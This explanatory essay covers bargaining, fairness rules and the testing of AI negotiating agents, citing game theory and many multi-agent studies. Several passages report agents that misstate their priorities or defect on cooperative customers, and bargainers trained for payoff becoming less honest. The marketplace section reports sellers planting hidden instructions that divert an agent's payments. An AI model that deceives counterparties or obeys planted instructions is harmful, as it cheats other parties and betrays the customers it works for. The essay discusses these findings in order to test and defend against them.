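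| | Value of a unit of A | Value of a unit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent 150, for a total of 300. If agent 1 takes all of A and agent 2 all of B, each gets 200 and the total is 400. Agents that negotiate A first and then B may split each good evenly and miss this trade. Chang calls the alternative a package deal, in which every proposal covers all the issues.

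An agent can look for such trades without disclosing its values. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 a choice between two packages that are each worth 200 to agent 1. In the first, agent 1 gets all of A and none of B, and in the second, it gets 75 units of A and 50 of B. The first package is worth 200 to agent 2 and the second is worth 125, so agent 2 picks the first. Its choice reveals which good it cares about more, at no loss to agent 1.

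Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models on tasks like this, with 30 negotiations per condition. In free conversation, successful negotiations achieved 75% and 76% of the possible total, about what an even split gives. When the models had to use a fixed format for offers, the first model's result barely changed, at 76%, while the second's rose to 84%. The test was too small to tell how larger models would do, but it suggests that a fixed format alone won't make every model look for trades.

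### Misstating priorities

Suppose agents 1 and 2 instead report their values to a mediator, which chooses the division with the highest Nash product. If both are honest, each gets the good it prefers and a payoff of 200. But agent 1 could claim that A is worth 1.2 to it and B 1.8. It still appears to care more about A than agent 2 does, so the mediator gives it all of A. Because agent 1 now seems to gain less from A, the mediator also gives it 16.7 units of B. Agent 1's true payoff rises to 216.7, and agent 2's falls to 166.7.

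The table gives the true payoffs if each agent can either be honest or exaggerate in this way, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 honest | Agent 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 honest | 200, 200 | 166.7, 216.7 |
| Agent 1 exaggerates | 216.7, 166.7 | 100, 100 |

If both exaggerate, the mediator believes that agent 1 prefers B and agent 2 prefers A, and it gives each the wrong good. Both then get less than they would from an even split. As in the game of chicken, each agent does best to exaggerate if the other is honest, and to be honest if the other exaggerates.

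In the supply contract, a buyer with high demand might pretend that its demand is low to get a cheaper contract, but it would then have to accept a quantity of 40 instead of 80. If the seller takes the same share of the surplus from both kinds of buyer, then given the expected profits, pretending increases the buyer's profit only when that share is above about 80%. In equilibrium, the seller gets a share that large when the buyer is much less patient than the seller.

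Liang and Xu analyzed the agents' reasoning and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3%. But imitation was least common when the buyer was impatient, which is when it would have been most useful. The models apparently knew the tactic but didn't work out when to use it. Later models, or models trained on their own profits, probably won't make the same mistake.

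### What mechanism design can prevent

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. A well-known success is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. No bidder can do better than to bid its true value, whatever the others bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. If all bid their true values, the third wins, pays 65 and gains 25. It would pay the same price if it bid 75 or 100, and would lose the item if it bid 60.

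In Albayaydh and Zhao's test of this auction, one Llama model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but the other did so only once. They conclude that the incentive to be honest doesn't automatically carry over to language models. However, the second model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, so against honest rivals it would always have won at the same price of 65. Since its errors cost it nothing, the test can't show whether it would bid more carefully if they were expensive.

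The same pricing idea doesn't solve the problem of one buyer and one seller. The broker with t = 0 used it, which made honesty the best strategy for both agents, but the broker lost 1/6 on average. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that some compromise is unavoidable. A platform could pay the 1/6, or the agents could accept that some worthwhile trades won't happen.

A third option is to have the companies commit before they know their own numbers. In the uniform example, they could sign a contract under which they trade whenever the reported v exceeds the reported c, and the buyer pays the seller

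1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not they trade. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed this kind of payment in the 1970s. A buyer that reports v′ instead of v changes its expected payoff only through the terms v·v′ − v′²/2, which are largest at v′ = v. The same is true for the seller, so honesty is an equilibrium. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and each company expects to gain 1/12 at the time of signing.

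But a buyer whose value turns out to be 0 expects to lose 1/12, so it would leave if it could. The contract therefore suits companies that trade often and can bind themselves for a whole year of orders. They must also agree in advance on how likely each value and cost is. If a company knows more about its future costs than it admits when signing, the private information that the contract was supposed to deal with already affects the negotiation over the contract itself.

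## When agents follow different rules of fairness

Two companies can know each other's limits exactly, both want a deal, and still not make one. In the bracket trade, the supplier may think the two companies should gain equally, which gives a price of 80. The manufacturer may think each should gain the same percentage of its own limit, which gives a price of 75. The supplier then gains 15 on its limit of 60 and the manufacturer saves 25 on its limit of 100, so both gain 25%. Both rules are defensible, and neither company is trying to cheat. But if each company trains its agent to refuse prices it considers unfair, the supplier's agent will refuse 75 and the manufacturer's will refuse 80. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a difference between agents over which welfare function should select the outcome.

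### Why symmetry helps

A two-player game is symmetric if, for every possible pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also possible. In the symmetric concert game, an impartial rule gives no grounds for favouring either friend, and a fair coin toss is acceptable under all four of the usual welfare functions. Principals who disagree about fairness in general can therefore agree on a coin toss in this game.

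Without a coin that both agents can see, the even-handed equilibrium is for each to randomise privately, which gives each a payoff of only 1.2. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA agents would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric version of the game.

In the uneven version, with payoffs of (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, the same four rules select different outcomes. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the other two select the coin toss. All four rules are impartial, so asking the principals to be impartial doesn't determine which outcome they should choose.

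### The 2021 experiments

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether this causes trouble for trained agents, using small neural networks and four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two games, a repeated version of the uneven concert game and a new version of Coins, are uneven bargaining problems. In the new version of Coins, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but a rule that values equality lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then.

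They trained some agents with LOLA, which has no stated welfare function. For the others, they generalised approximate Markov tit-for-tat so that the developer can train the cooperative policy on any welfare function, not just the sum of the rewards. They used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one,

w(π) = J₁(π) + J₂(π) − β · E[ |e₁ − e₂| ]

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the two agents' rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and β sets the penalty for a gap between them. For a single evening, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so this function prefers Stravinsky when β is above 1/3.

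Measuring success with one welfare function would favour the agents trained on it. Stastny and colleagues therefore used a normalised score:

score(π) = max over w in W of [ w(π) − w(πᵈ) ] / [ w* − w(πᵈ) ]

Here W is the set of welfare functions in the experiment, πᵈ is a pair of policies that fails to cooperate, and w* is the highest value of w that any pair of policies can reach. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions, and πᵈ scores 0.

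Suppose W contains the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Meeting at either concert scores 1. The fair coin toss reaches 4.5/5 = 0.9 under the utilitarian rule and 1.5/2 = 0.75 under the egalitarian rule, so it scores the higher value, 0.9. It would score 1 if W also contained the Nash rule, which recommends it. The score measures waste but not exploitation, since it ignores who benefits, and an agent that always gives in to its partner can score 1.

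In the two social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, the score fell a little when agents from separate runs followed the same welfare function, and steeply when they followed different ones. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from March 2021, give the average payoffs in the repeated concert game, with 40 training runs for each method:

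| Agents | Trained together | From separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

Most LOLA runs settled on Bach every time, Stravinsky every time, or alternating between them. Agents did well with their partner from the same run, but pairing agents from different runs roughly halved both agents' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, all pairs from different runs cooperated. Nobody had chosen a rule of fairness for the LOLA agents, so two companies that ran identical code could end up with incompatible agents because their random seeds differed.

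The appendix of the later paper gives normalised scores for tit-for-tat agents in the uneven coin game. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. When the first player was utilitarian and the second inequity-averse, the score was 0.12, but with the rules swapped it was 0.92. This is probably because each agent followed the rule that favoured itself in the lower-scoring pairing and the rule that favoured its partner in the higher-scoring one. An agent that lets its partner take disagreement coins loses nothing if the partner never takes any. In the concert game, however, even mutual generosity fails, because the row agent goes to Stravinsky and the column agent goes to Bach, each for the other's sake.

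These results probably make agents that share a rule look more reliable than they are. Training on the utilitarian function in the concert game sometimes produced agents that met at Stravinsky, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. A company that didn't notice the problem might deploy such an agent.

The complete failure in the last row of the table is partly a result of the method. Tit-for-tat punishes a partner that gains by deviating, but an agent gains nothing by attending a concert alone, so neither was punished and each kept going to its own concert. In the coin game, the agents made the opposite mistake by classifying some moves that were meant to be fair as defection and punishing them.

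### Evidence from language models

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with language models trained separately on different welfare functions, though more recent work covers parts of the problem.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of one model, unable to communicate, both chose option A in the symmetric concert game. One received 3 and the other 2, whereas private randomising would have given each 1.2 on average. But copies of one model are more like agents from the same training run than like strangers. Their choices match because they have the same habits, and one of them always gets the smaller payoff.

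In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models repeatedly played a version of the concert game. By the end, Claude 3.5 was coordinating almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed. Newer models may well do better. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently helped models in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the concert game, where they slightly reduced coordination for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the 2021 pattern, since "let's cooperate" is a useful message only if both players know what cooperating means. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and weaker in coordination games. It adds that coordination improved with SCoT, a prompting method that has the model predict the other player's move before choosing its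 own.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest to testing rival rules of fairness. In it, two agents debate how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care places and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent consults texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, while the other has either no assigned framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. After three rounds, the joint allocation could meet fairness standards that neither agent would have met alone, and the first agent partly moderated a biased partner but did not convert it.

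A biased partner isn't defending a reasonable rule, though. Each agent also submitted its own final allocation, so there was no penalty for failing to agree. The agents didn't consistently choose what their own framework recommended, so a developer who assigns a welfare function in a prompt should check that the agent follows it.

### Checking the rule before punishing

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a test for deviations, and a punishment for them. A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what it has observed. Their norm-adaptive version of tit-for-tat works as follows:

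1. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions and trains a cooperative policy for each.
2. The agent starts with one of them, which it picks at random or by preference.
3. If the partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set.
4. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

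With enough time, two agents fail to agree only if their sets of welfare functions don't overlap. In the uneven coin game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when the first did.

The new draw should be random. If both agents switched after every mismatch, they would keep missing each other, as the best-response learners did in the symmetric game. If both draw Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability, they match half the time and lose one evening on average before they agree.

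Suppose the row agent draws Bach 90% of the time instead. Against a partner who draws both equally often, the average delay is still one evening, but they now settle on Bach 90% of the time, so each agent has a reason to tilt the draw towards its own favourite. If the column agent favours Stravinsky just as strongly, however, the chance of a match on any evening falls to 18%, and they both lose about 4.6 evenings on average.

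A selfish partner can also pass the check in step 3 by adopting whichever recognised rule favours it, and the agent will treat this as good faith. With a longer list of rules, more behaviour passes the check, so a principal should include only rules it could accept even when they favour the other side. Like punishment, the check requires the partner's reward function, and rescaling that function can make the result wrong. For example, if the column agent's developer triples that agent's rewards, its insistence on Stravinsky looks like an attempt to maximise the total reward.

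### The price of flexibility

Suppose a rigid agent accepts only the rule that selects its favourite concert, while a flexible agent accepts both rules. The payoffs per evening in the uneven concert game are then:

| | Column agent rigid | Column agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent rigid | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row agent flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This illustrative table simplifies the problem by assuming that the agents announce which rules they accept before play and then follow one drawn with equal probability from those they share, so they lose no evenings while searching. In their draft, Stastny and colleagues obtained the same average payoffs by applying this procedure to trained tit-for-tat agents.

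Two flexible agents always reach an agreement, but each principal would gain by making its own agent rigid if the other agent stayed flexible. The row agent's payoff would rise from 3 to 4, or the column agent's from 1.5 to 2. If both principals do this, both get nothing. This is a game of chicken with three equilibria. In two of them, exactly one agent is rigid. In the third, each principal chooses a rigid agent with probability 1/3. Bargaining then breaks down one time in nine, and the row and column agents earn 2.67 and 1.33 on average, less than if both were flexible. Deciding how flexible to make an agent is therefore itself a bargaining problem.

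In a pure coordination game, a flexible agent that accepts either letter does at least as well as a rigid one against every partner, because it doesn't care which letter they choose.

The conflict between flexibility and safety extends beyond tit-for-tat. Suppose the row agent in the concert game uses its policy from the utilitarian equilibrium and the column agent uses its policy from the egalitarian one. The row agent can't earn more than 2, its payoff in the egalitarian equilibrium. Otherwise it would gain by switching to its utilitarian policy there, and the egalitarian equilibrium wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the column agent can't earn more than 1. Two such agents therefore can't do better than (2, 1), however well their developers design them. Stastny and colleagues conclude that any policy exceeding this limit against agents with other rules is no longer part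 of an equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it.

The agents can also do much worse than (2, 1). The column agent's harshest punishment is to go to Stravinsky, where the row agent can get at most 2. The row agent's harshest punishment is to go to Bach, where the column agent can get at most 1. If both punish, they go to different concerts and each earn zero. Punishing a partner and insisting on one's favourite concert are the same action in this game, so neither agent can tell from one evening which the other is doing.

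A flexible agent can discourage exploitation by sometimes refusing to follow a rigid partner's rule. Suppose it follows the rule with probability c and otherwise lets the deal fail. A rigid column agent then gets 2c on average, compared with 1.5 if it were flexible, so it does worse by being rigid when c is below 0.75. The threshold is the same for a row agent, which gets 4c on average if rigid and 3 if flexible. This only deters principals who know about the refusals before they choose their agents. If the partner is rigid anyway, the refusals just lose deals.

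Current language models may be too accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), models accepted most offers, while Bayesian agents often rejected them. People made strategic concessions motivated by fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) similarly reports that models reach agreement easily, but that their agreements are seldom both efficient and even. Other agents can easily exploit such habits. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a model fine-tuned against a fixed opponent model earned significantly more than that opponent.

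Principals can avoid much of this by agreeing on one welfare function before training. In a complicated environment, they probably can't agree on every detail of how to apply it, but even a short list of rules that both accept would prevent the worst outcome.

### Conventions among agents with different tastes

Agents can also coordinate by following a convention, without any view about fairness. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road because other drivers do. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies how such conventions form when agents prefer different ones.

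In the simulation, 24 agents share a field of berries in five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of the field has the same colour, and agents can replant unripe berries in a new colour. A field of a single colour is therefore best for everyone, but groups with different favourites disagree about which colour. With two groups and two colours, this is essentially Bach or Stravinsky, except that the agents have to learn how to carry out their choice. Each agent has its own neural network and learns independently.

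Group size, strength of preference and visibility all affected which colour spread. In a long training run, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. The field gradually turned red, and members of the blue group and later the yellow group learned to plant red. In another test, 8 agents with a very high reward for their colour shifted the field towards it against 16 others. With four groups of equal size, the colour the researchers made brightest prevailed. If the field began entirely yellow, the agents left it yellow even when they all preferred red.

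None of these influences is a principle of fairness. The result with strong preferences resembles the utilitarian rule, but a developer would gain the same advantage by increasing its agent's rewards.

Köster and colleagues also found that agents mostly stopped planting the leading colour once it covered about 58% of the field, because each preferred to eat while others did the work. When several groups competed, they often overwrote each other's planting and no colour got far ahead. The agents were also slow to change a convention. In one experiment, the researchers drew the players for each episode at random from a pool of 12 networks, so the most popular colour varied, but the agents didn't learn to adapt to the group they were in. A convention that works within one population may therefore help little when its members meet outsiders.

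### Focal points between strangers

People without a shared convention can sometimes coordinate on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. He asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. This works only if both people find the same option obvious.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and the other three each choose a different remaining option, two random players match with probability 42/90 ≈ 0.47, for a score of 1.87, compared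 with about 1 when players choose at random.

When asked to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They tended to choose central options, whereas people used cultural cues. Asking the models to pick the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above, but giving them more time to reason did not help. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixture of families, so a company that tests its agent only against models from the same family will overestimate how well it coordinates with others.

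These questions involve no conflict of interest. To study conflict, Aharon and colleagues used the Bargaining Table, a two-player game on a 9-by-9 board with several disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If the assignments of a disk match, the chosen player gets its value. Otherwise, both players lose 20% of that value. Each disk is thus a small bargaining problem, and an obvious convention is that the nearer player takes it.

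Two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, played against choices that students had made in an earlier study. These are the average payoffs, with the human's first:

| Prompt | GPT-oss-20B | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.8, 28.5 | 32.0, 28.5 |
| Asks for cooperation | 18.1, 29.9 | 32.9, 29.1 |
| Asks for greed | 15.0, 25.3 | 31.5, 27.3 |

With the standard prompt, the larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but its human partners earned 70% more. The larger model rarely contested a disk and played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player. Prompting the model to be greedy lowered both players' payoffs, so in this game, respecting the convention earned more than trying to take more.

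The nearest-player convention is efficient, but it may not be fair. If the valuable disks all lie close to one player, that player gets nearly everything. The students' choices were also recorded in advance, so the students couldn't respond to the model. A person who noticed that the model reliably gave up disks far from it might start claiming some of the disks nearer to it too.

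## Testing agents against partners they were not trained with

Suppose the manufacturer has trained its buying agent and wants to know how it will perform against the supplier's agent, which it was not trained with. Its developers can pair agents from separate training runs, train an adversary, bring in unfamiliar partners, change the incentives, and finally test the agent with people and real goods. This order makes sense because the early tests cost little, while the last can be expensive.

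### Cross-play between training runs

The developers start with a cross-play table for several training runs. Suppose three runs of the uneven concert game produce three habits. The agents from run 1 always go to Bach, those from run 2 always go to Stravinsky, and those from run 3 alternate, starting with Bach. These are the average payoffs per evening:

| | Column agent, run 1 | Column agent, run 2 | Column agent, run 3 |
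|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent, run 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| Row agent, run 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row agent, run 3 | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 3, 1.5 |

On the diagonal, where agents play with the partners they were trained with, every pair meets every evening and the average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. Off the diagonal, where agents play with partners they were not trained with, the averages are 1 and 0.5, which is two thirds lower.

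The position of the bad cells helps developers find the cause. Agents from runs 1 and 2 never meet, whichever run supplies the row agent, so their habits are incompatible. If one agent did badly with every partner except the one it trained with, the developers should look for a fault in that agent instead.

Runs that differ only in their seed share a reward scale, a welfare function and usually a base model, but the supplier's agent may share none of these. Experiments by Stastny and colleagues (2021) showed that a difference in welfare functions alone can stop agents from coordinating, so the table should include runs with other welfare functions as well as other base models. The 90 off-diagonal cells from ten runs are not independent results, so the developers should calculate the uncertainty over runs.

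### An adversary for the frozen agent

Partners from other training runs aren't trained to exploit the agent. To measure how much a partner could gain by exploiting it, the developers freeze the agent and train a new partner against it. The new partner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, by Garrido-Merchán's result for fixed opponents, so the developers can use any standard algorithm to train it.

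In an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, the adversary learns to defect every time against an agent that always cooperates. It gets 5 points a round instead of 3, and the agent gets 0 instead of 3. Against tit-for-tat, its best strategy is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the last. It then gets a total of 26 points instead of 24, a gain of 0.25 a round, and the agent loses 0.375 a round.

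The adversary should maximise its own reward, because one trained to minimise the agent's reward would refuse every deal in the bracket trade, and all buying agents would look equally bad.

If the adversary finds no weakness, its training may have gone badly. The developers can check this by first training it against an agent with a known weakness, such as unconditional cooperation. They should also train adversaries from several base models, in case one finds a weakness that the others miss.

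Testing agents against partners scripted to apply pressure takes fewer resources and can serve as a first check. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against sellers that beg or insult. A trained Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.695 against the begging seller and 0.499 against the insulting one, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 0.380 and 0.126. But these sellers only follow a prompt, so the test can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought of.

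Developers can also try to train the weakness away. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, maximise

u − λₑ·e − λ꜀·c − λₓ·x

where u is the agent's payoff with cooperative partners, e is how much more than a fair payoff a set of adversaries earns against it, c measures harmful collusion and x measures harm to others or waste. The λs are weights. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first imitated scripted strategies and then trained on this objective. The table gives e, so lower is better:

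| Game and model | Original model | After imitation | After penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Negotiation over several issues, Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Negotiation over one issue, Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
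| Simple poker, Gemma | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple poker, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00, later 0.85 |

The method worked well in negotiation, where Gemma's payoff also rose from 6.04 to 10.93. It did not help Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, and the figure in the paper's text, 0.625 at every stage, also shows no gain. In the auctions, the combined score stayed negative for both models, and Qwen was easier to exploit at the end than before any training. Qwen's poker agent reached zero at step 75 but was worse than the original model by the end, so developers need to test the exact version they will deploy. Imitation made the agents more exploitable in four of the eight rows, although Arumugam and colleagues write that it did so in every game.

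A zero here is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversaries came from a fixed list and did not learn. It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a penalty that is the same for the whole group cancels out. For example, subtracting 2 from payoffs of 3 and 5 still leaves one payoff 1 below their average and the other 1 above it. Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and say they calculated the penalty separately for each attempt, but their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty. If their code does the same, the improvement came from training on payoffs alone. They report no comparison with such training.

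An agent that resists exploitation may still exploit others. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models retaliated against defecting partners in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But as suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a reference agent by defecting on a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not make the models comply. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) similarly reports that training a buyer or a seller for its own payoff made it a stronger bargainer but less honest. A second frozen-agent test should therefore use a partner that always keeps its agreements, and count how often the agent breaks them.

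### Unfamiliar partners with other objectives

Most partners have their own goals and are neither copies of the agent nor trained to exploit it. A fair test needs such partners, and the developers must not have used them to train the agent or to choose between versions of it.

Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, is a set of games and partners for testing agents. Each test scenario combines a game with a background population, a group of ready-made agents that join the ones under test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, with background agents that the researchers produced by reinforcement learning. The tested agents may practise the game beforehand, but they meet these partners only in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that without such a test, agents that train together can seem to improve when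 they are only overfitting to each other.

A score on a Melting Pot game doesn't always measure how an agent treats unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out the test scenarios, which introduce such partners, and rewarded every agent with the sum of all the agents' rewards, so the agents no longer had different objectives. In the summary table of *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026), one version of the new method gets 100% on all three games shown and the weakest method gets exactly 0% on each, which suggests that the percentages only compare the methods with each other. The table has no separate score for play with unfamiliar partners.

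The 2024 Concordia contest applied the Melting Pot approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Teams wrote code around one fixed model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could gain an advantage by using a larger model. The agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, organised strikes, negotiated an alliance between villages and played small games on a reality show.

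Each scenario placed either a few outsiders among a majority of copies of the tested agent (a resident scenario) or the tested agent among a majority of outsiders (a visitor scenario). During a strike, for example, a resident scenario can test whether the group holds together when some workers refuse to join, and a visitor scenario can test whether a newcomer notices what the others are doing. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 that the teams had not seen. The best agents then played each other.

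The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Of the 25 teams' agents, only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, a sign of overfitting.

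Today's models may well score higher, since Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text. A more lasting limitation is that the score can't test agents that disagree about what cooperation requires, because the organisers decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative and measured how many agents followed them. This method does avoid comparing one agent's payoff with another's.

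For the bracket trade, the developers could write one seller that cares mostly about delivery dates, one that needs cash this week and one that insists on equal percentage gains. With the last seller, they can use the normalised score from the 2021 experiments to distinguish a wasteful outcome from an efficient one that follows the seller's rule.

Developers should judge an agent by its deals rather than by what it says about its partners. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models identified a hidden adversary within a few negotiations but didn't fully use that knowledge in their agreements.

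### Changing the stakes

An agent that cooperates with everyone may be doing so out of habit, regardless of the payoffs. The developers can test this by changing only the payoffs. If the two companies have agreed on the Nash rule, a verified offer of 90 from a rival seller should lower the price of a box from 80 to 75. If the agent still pays 80, it is ignoring the rival offer.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability p that a catastrophe destroys everything they have left.

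An equal share of the target is 20, so each player keeps 20 if the group just reaches it with equal contributions. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). These amounts are equal at p = 0.5. The group does best to contribute nothing below that risk and to reach the target exactly above it. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at every risk below 1, because one player can't reach the target alone.

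The study covered five models and 3,950 games. In the basic design, six copies of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 1. The best possible payoff averages 25.5 across these levels.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
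| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the models paid to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen. Grok reached the target every time but kept paying after the pool was full. Qwen paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and usually nothing in the tenth, so its groups missed the target by the amount of that last payment.

At risks between 0.5 and 1, Qwen and Grok groups earned less in most games than they would have in the worst equilibrium, where nobody contributes. At a risk of 0.7, each player expects 12 units in that equilibrium. If all six contribute 18 and miss the target, each expects 0.3 × 22 = 6.6, and if they all contribute 35, each keeps 5.

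The original prompt described the pool as a climate account and never told the players their goal. When Huynh and colleagues stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk. At a risk of 0.1 they still paid about 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna matched its payments to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9. A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 at low risk, but caution can't explain paying at zero risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT usually answered correctly when asked which plan paid more, so ignorance was not the main problem either.

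The models also played 1,000 games with five scripted partners. They played perfectly in 186, and in all of these the best response happened to be the equal share. With partners that never contributed, Qwen put in another 12.1 units and Grok another 11.1 after the target was out of reach.

Gemini groups always reached the target in self-play, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini agents split the target exactly, so one missing payment of 2 units is enough to fail. Claude and Grok agents pay more than they need to, and their groups still reached the target with a Qwen agent in them.

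The evidence comes from one game and from models that companies would plausibly run in large numbers, not from the strongest ones. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some payments into a full pool may have been arithmetic errors. Contributions made when the risk was zero are better evidence of a habit, because a model needs no arithmetic to avoid them.

### Markets, people and real goods

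*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order is worth twice its average price to the customer if it includes everything they asked for, and nothing otherwise. If the average price is $20, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 from a complete order and loses $18 if the order lacks the outdoor seating they requested.

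When the search system returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary text search, customers gained less when the system returned longer lists. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

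The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time when three businesses were identical. A seller could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price. Some sellers added false awards or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller.

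The study used models from 2025 in an artificial market where the customers, businesses and money were all simulated. The agents did not learn from earlier purchases. The study is useful for finding faults before a trial with people, but it can't replace one.

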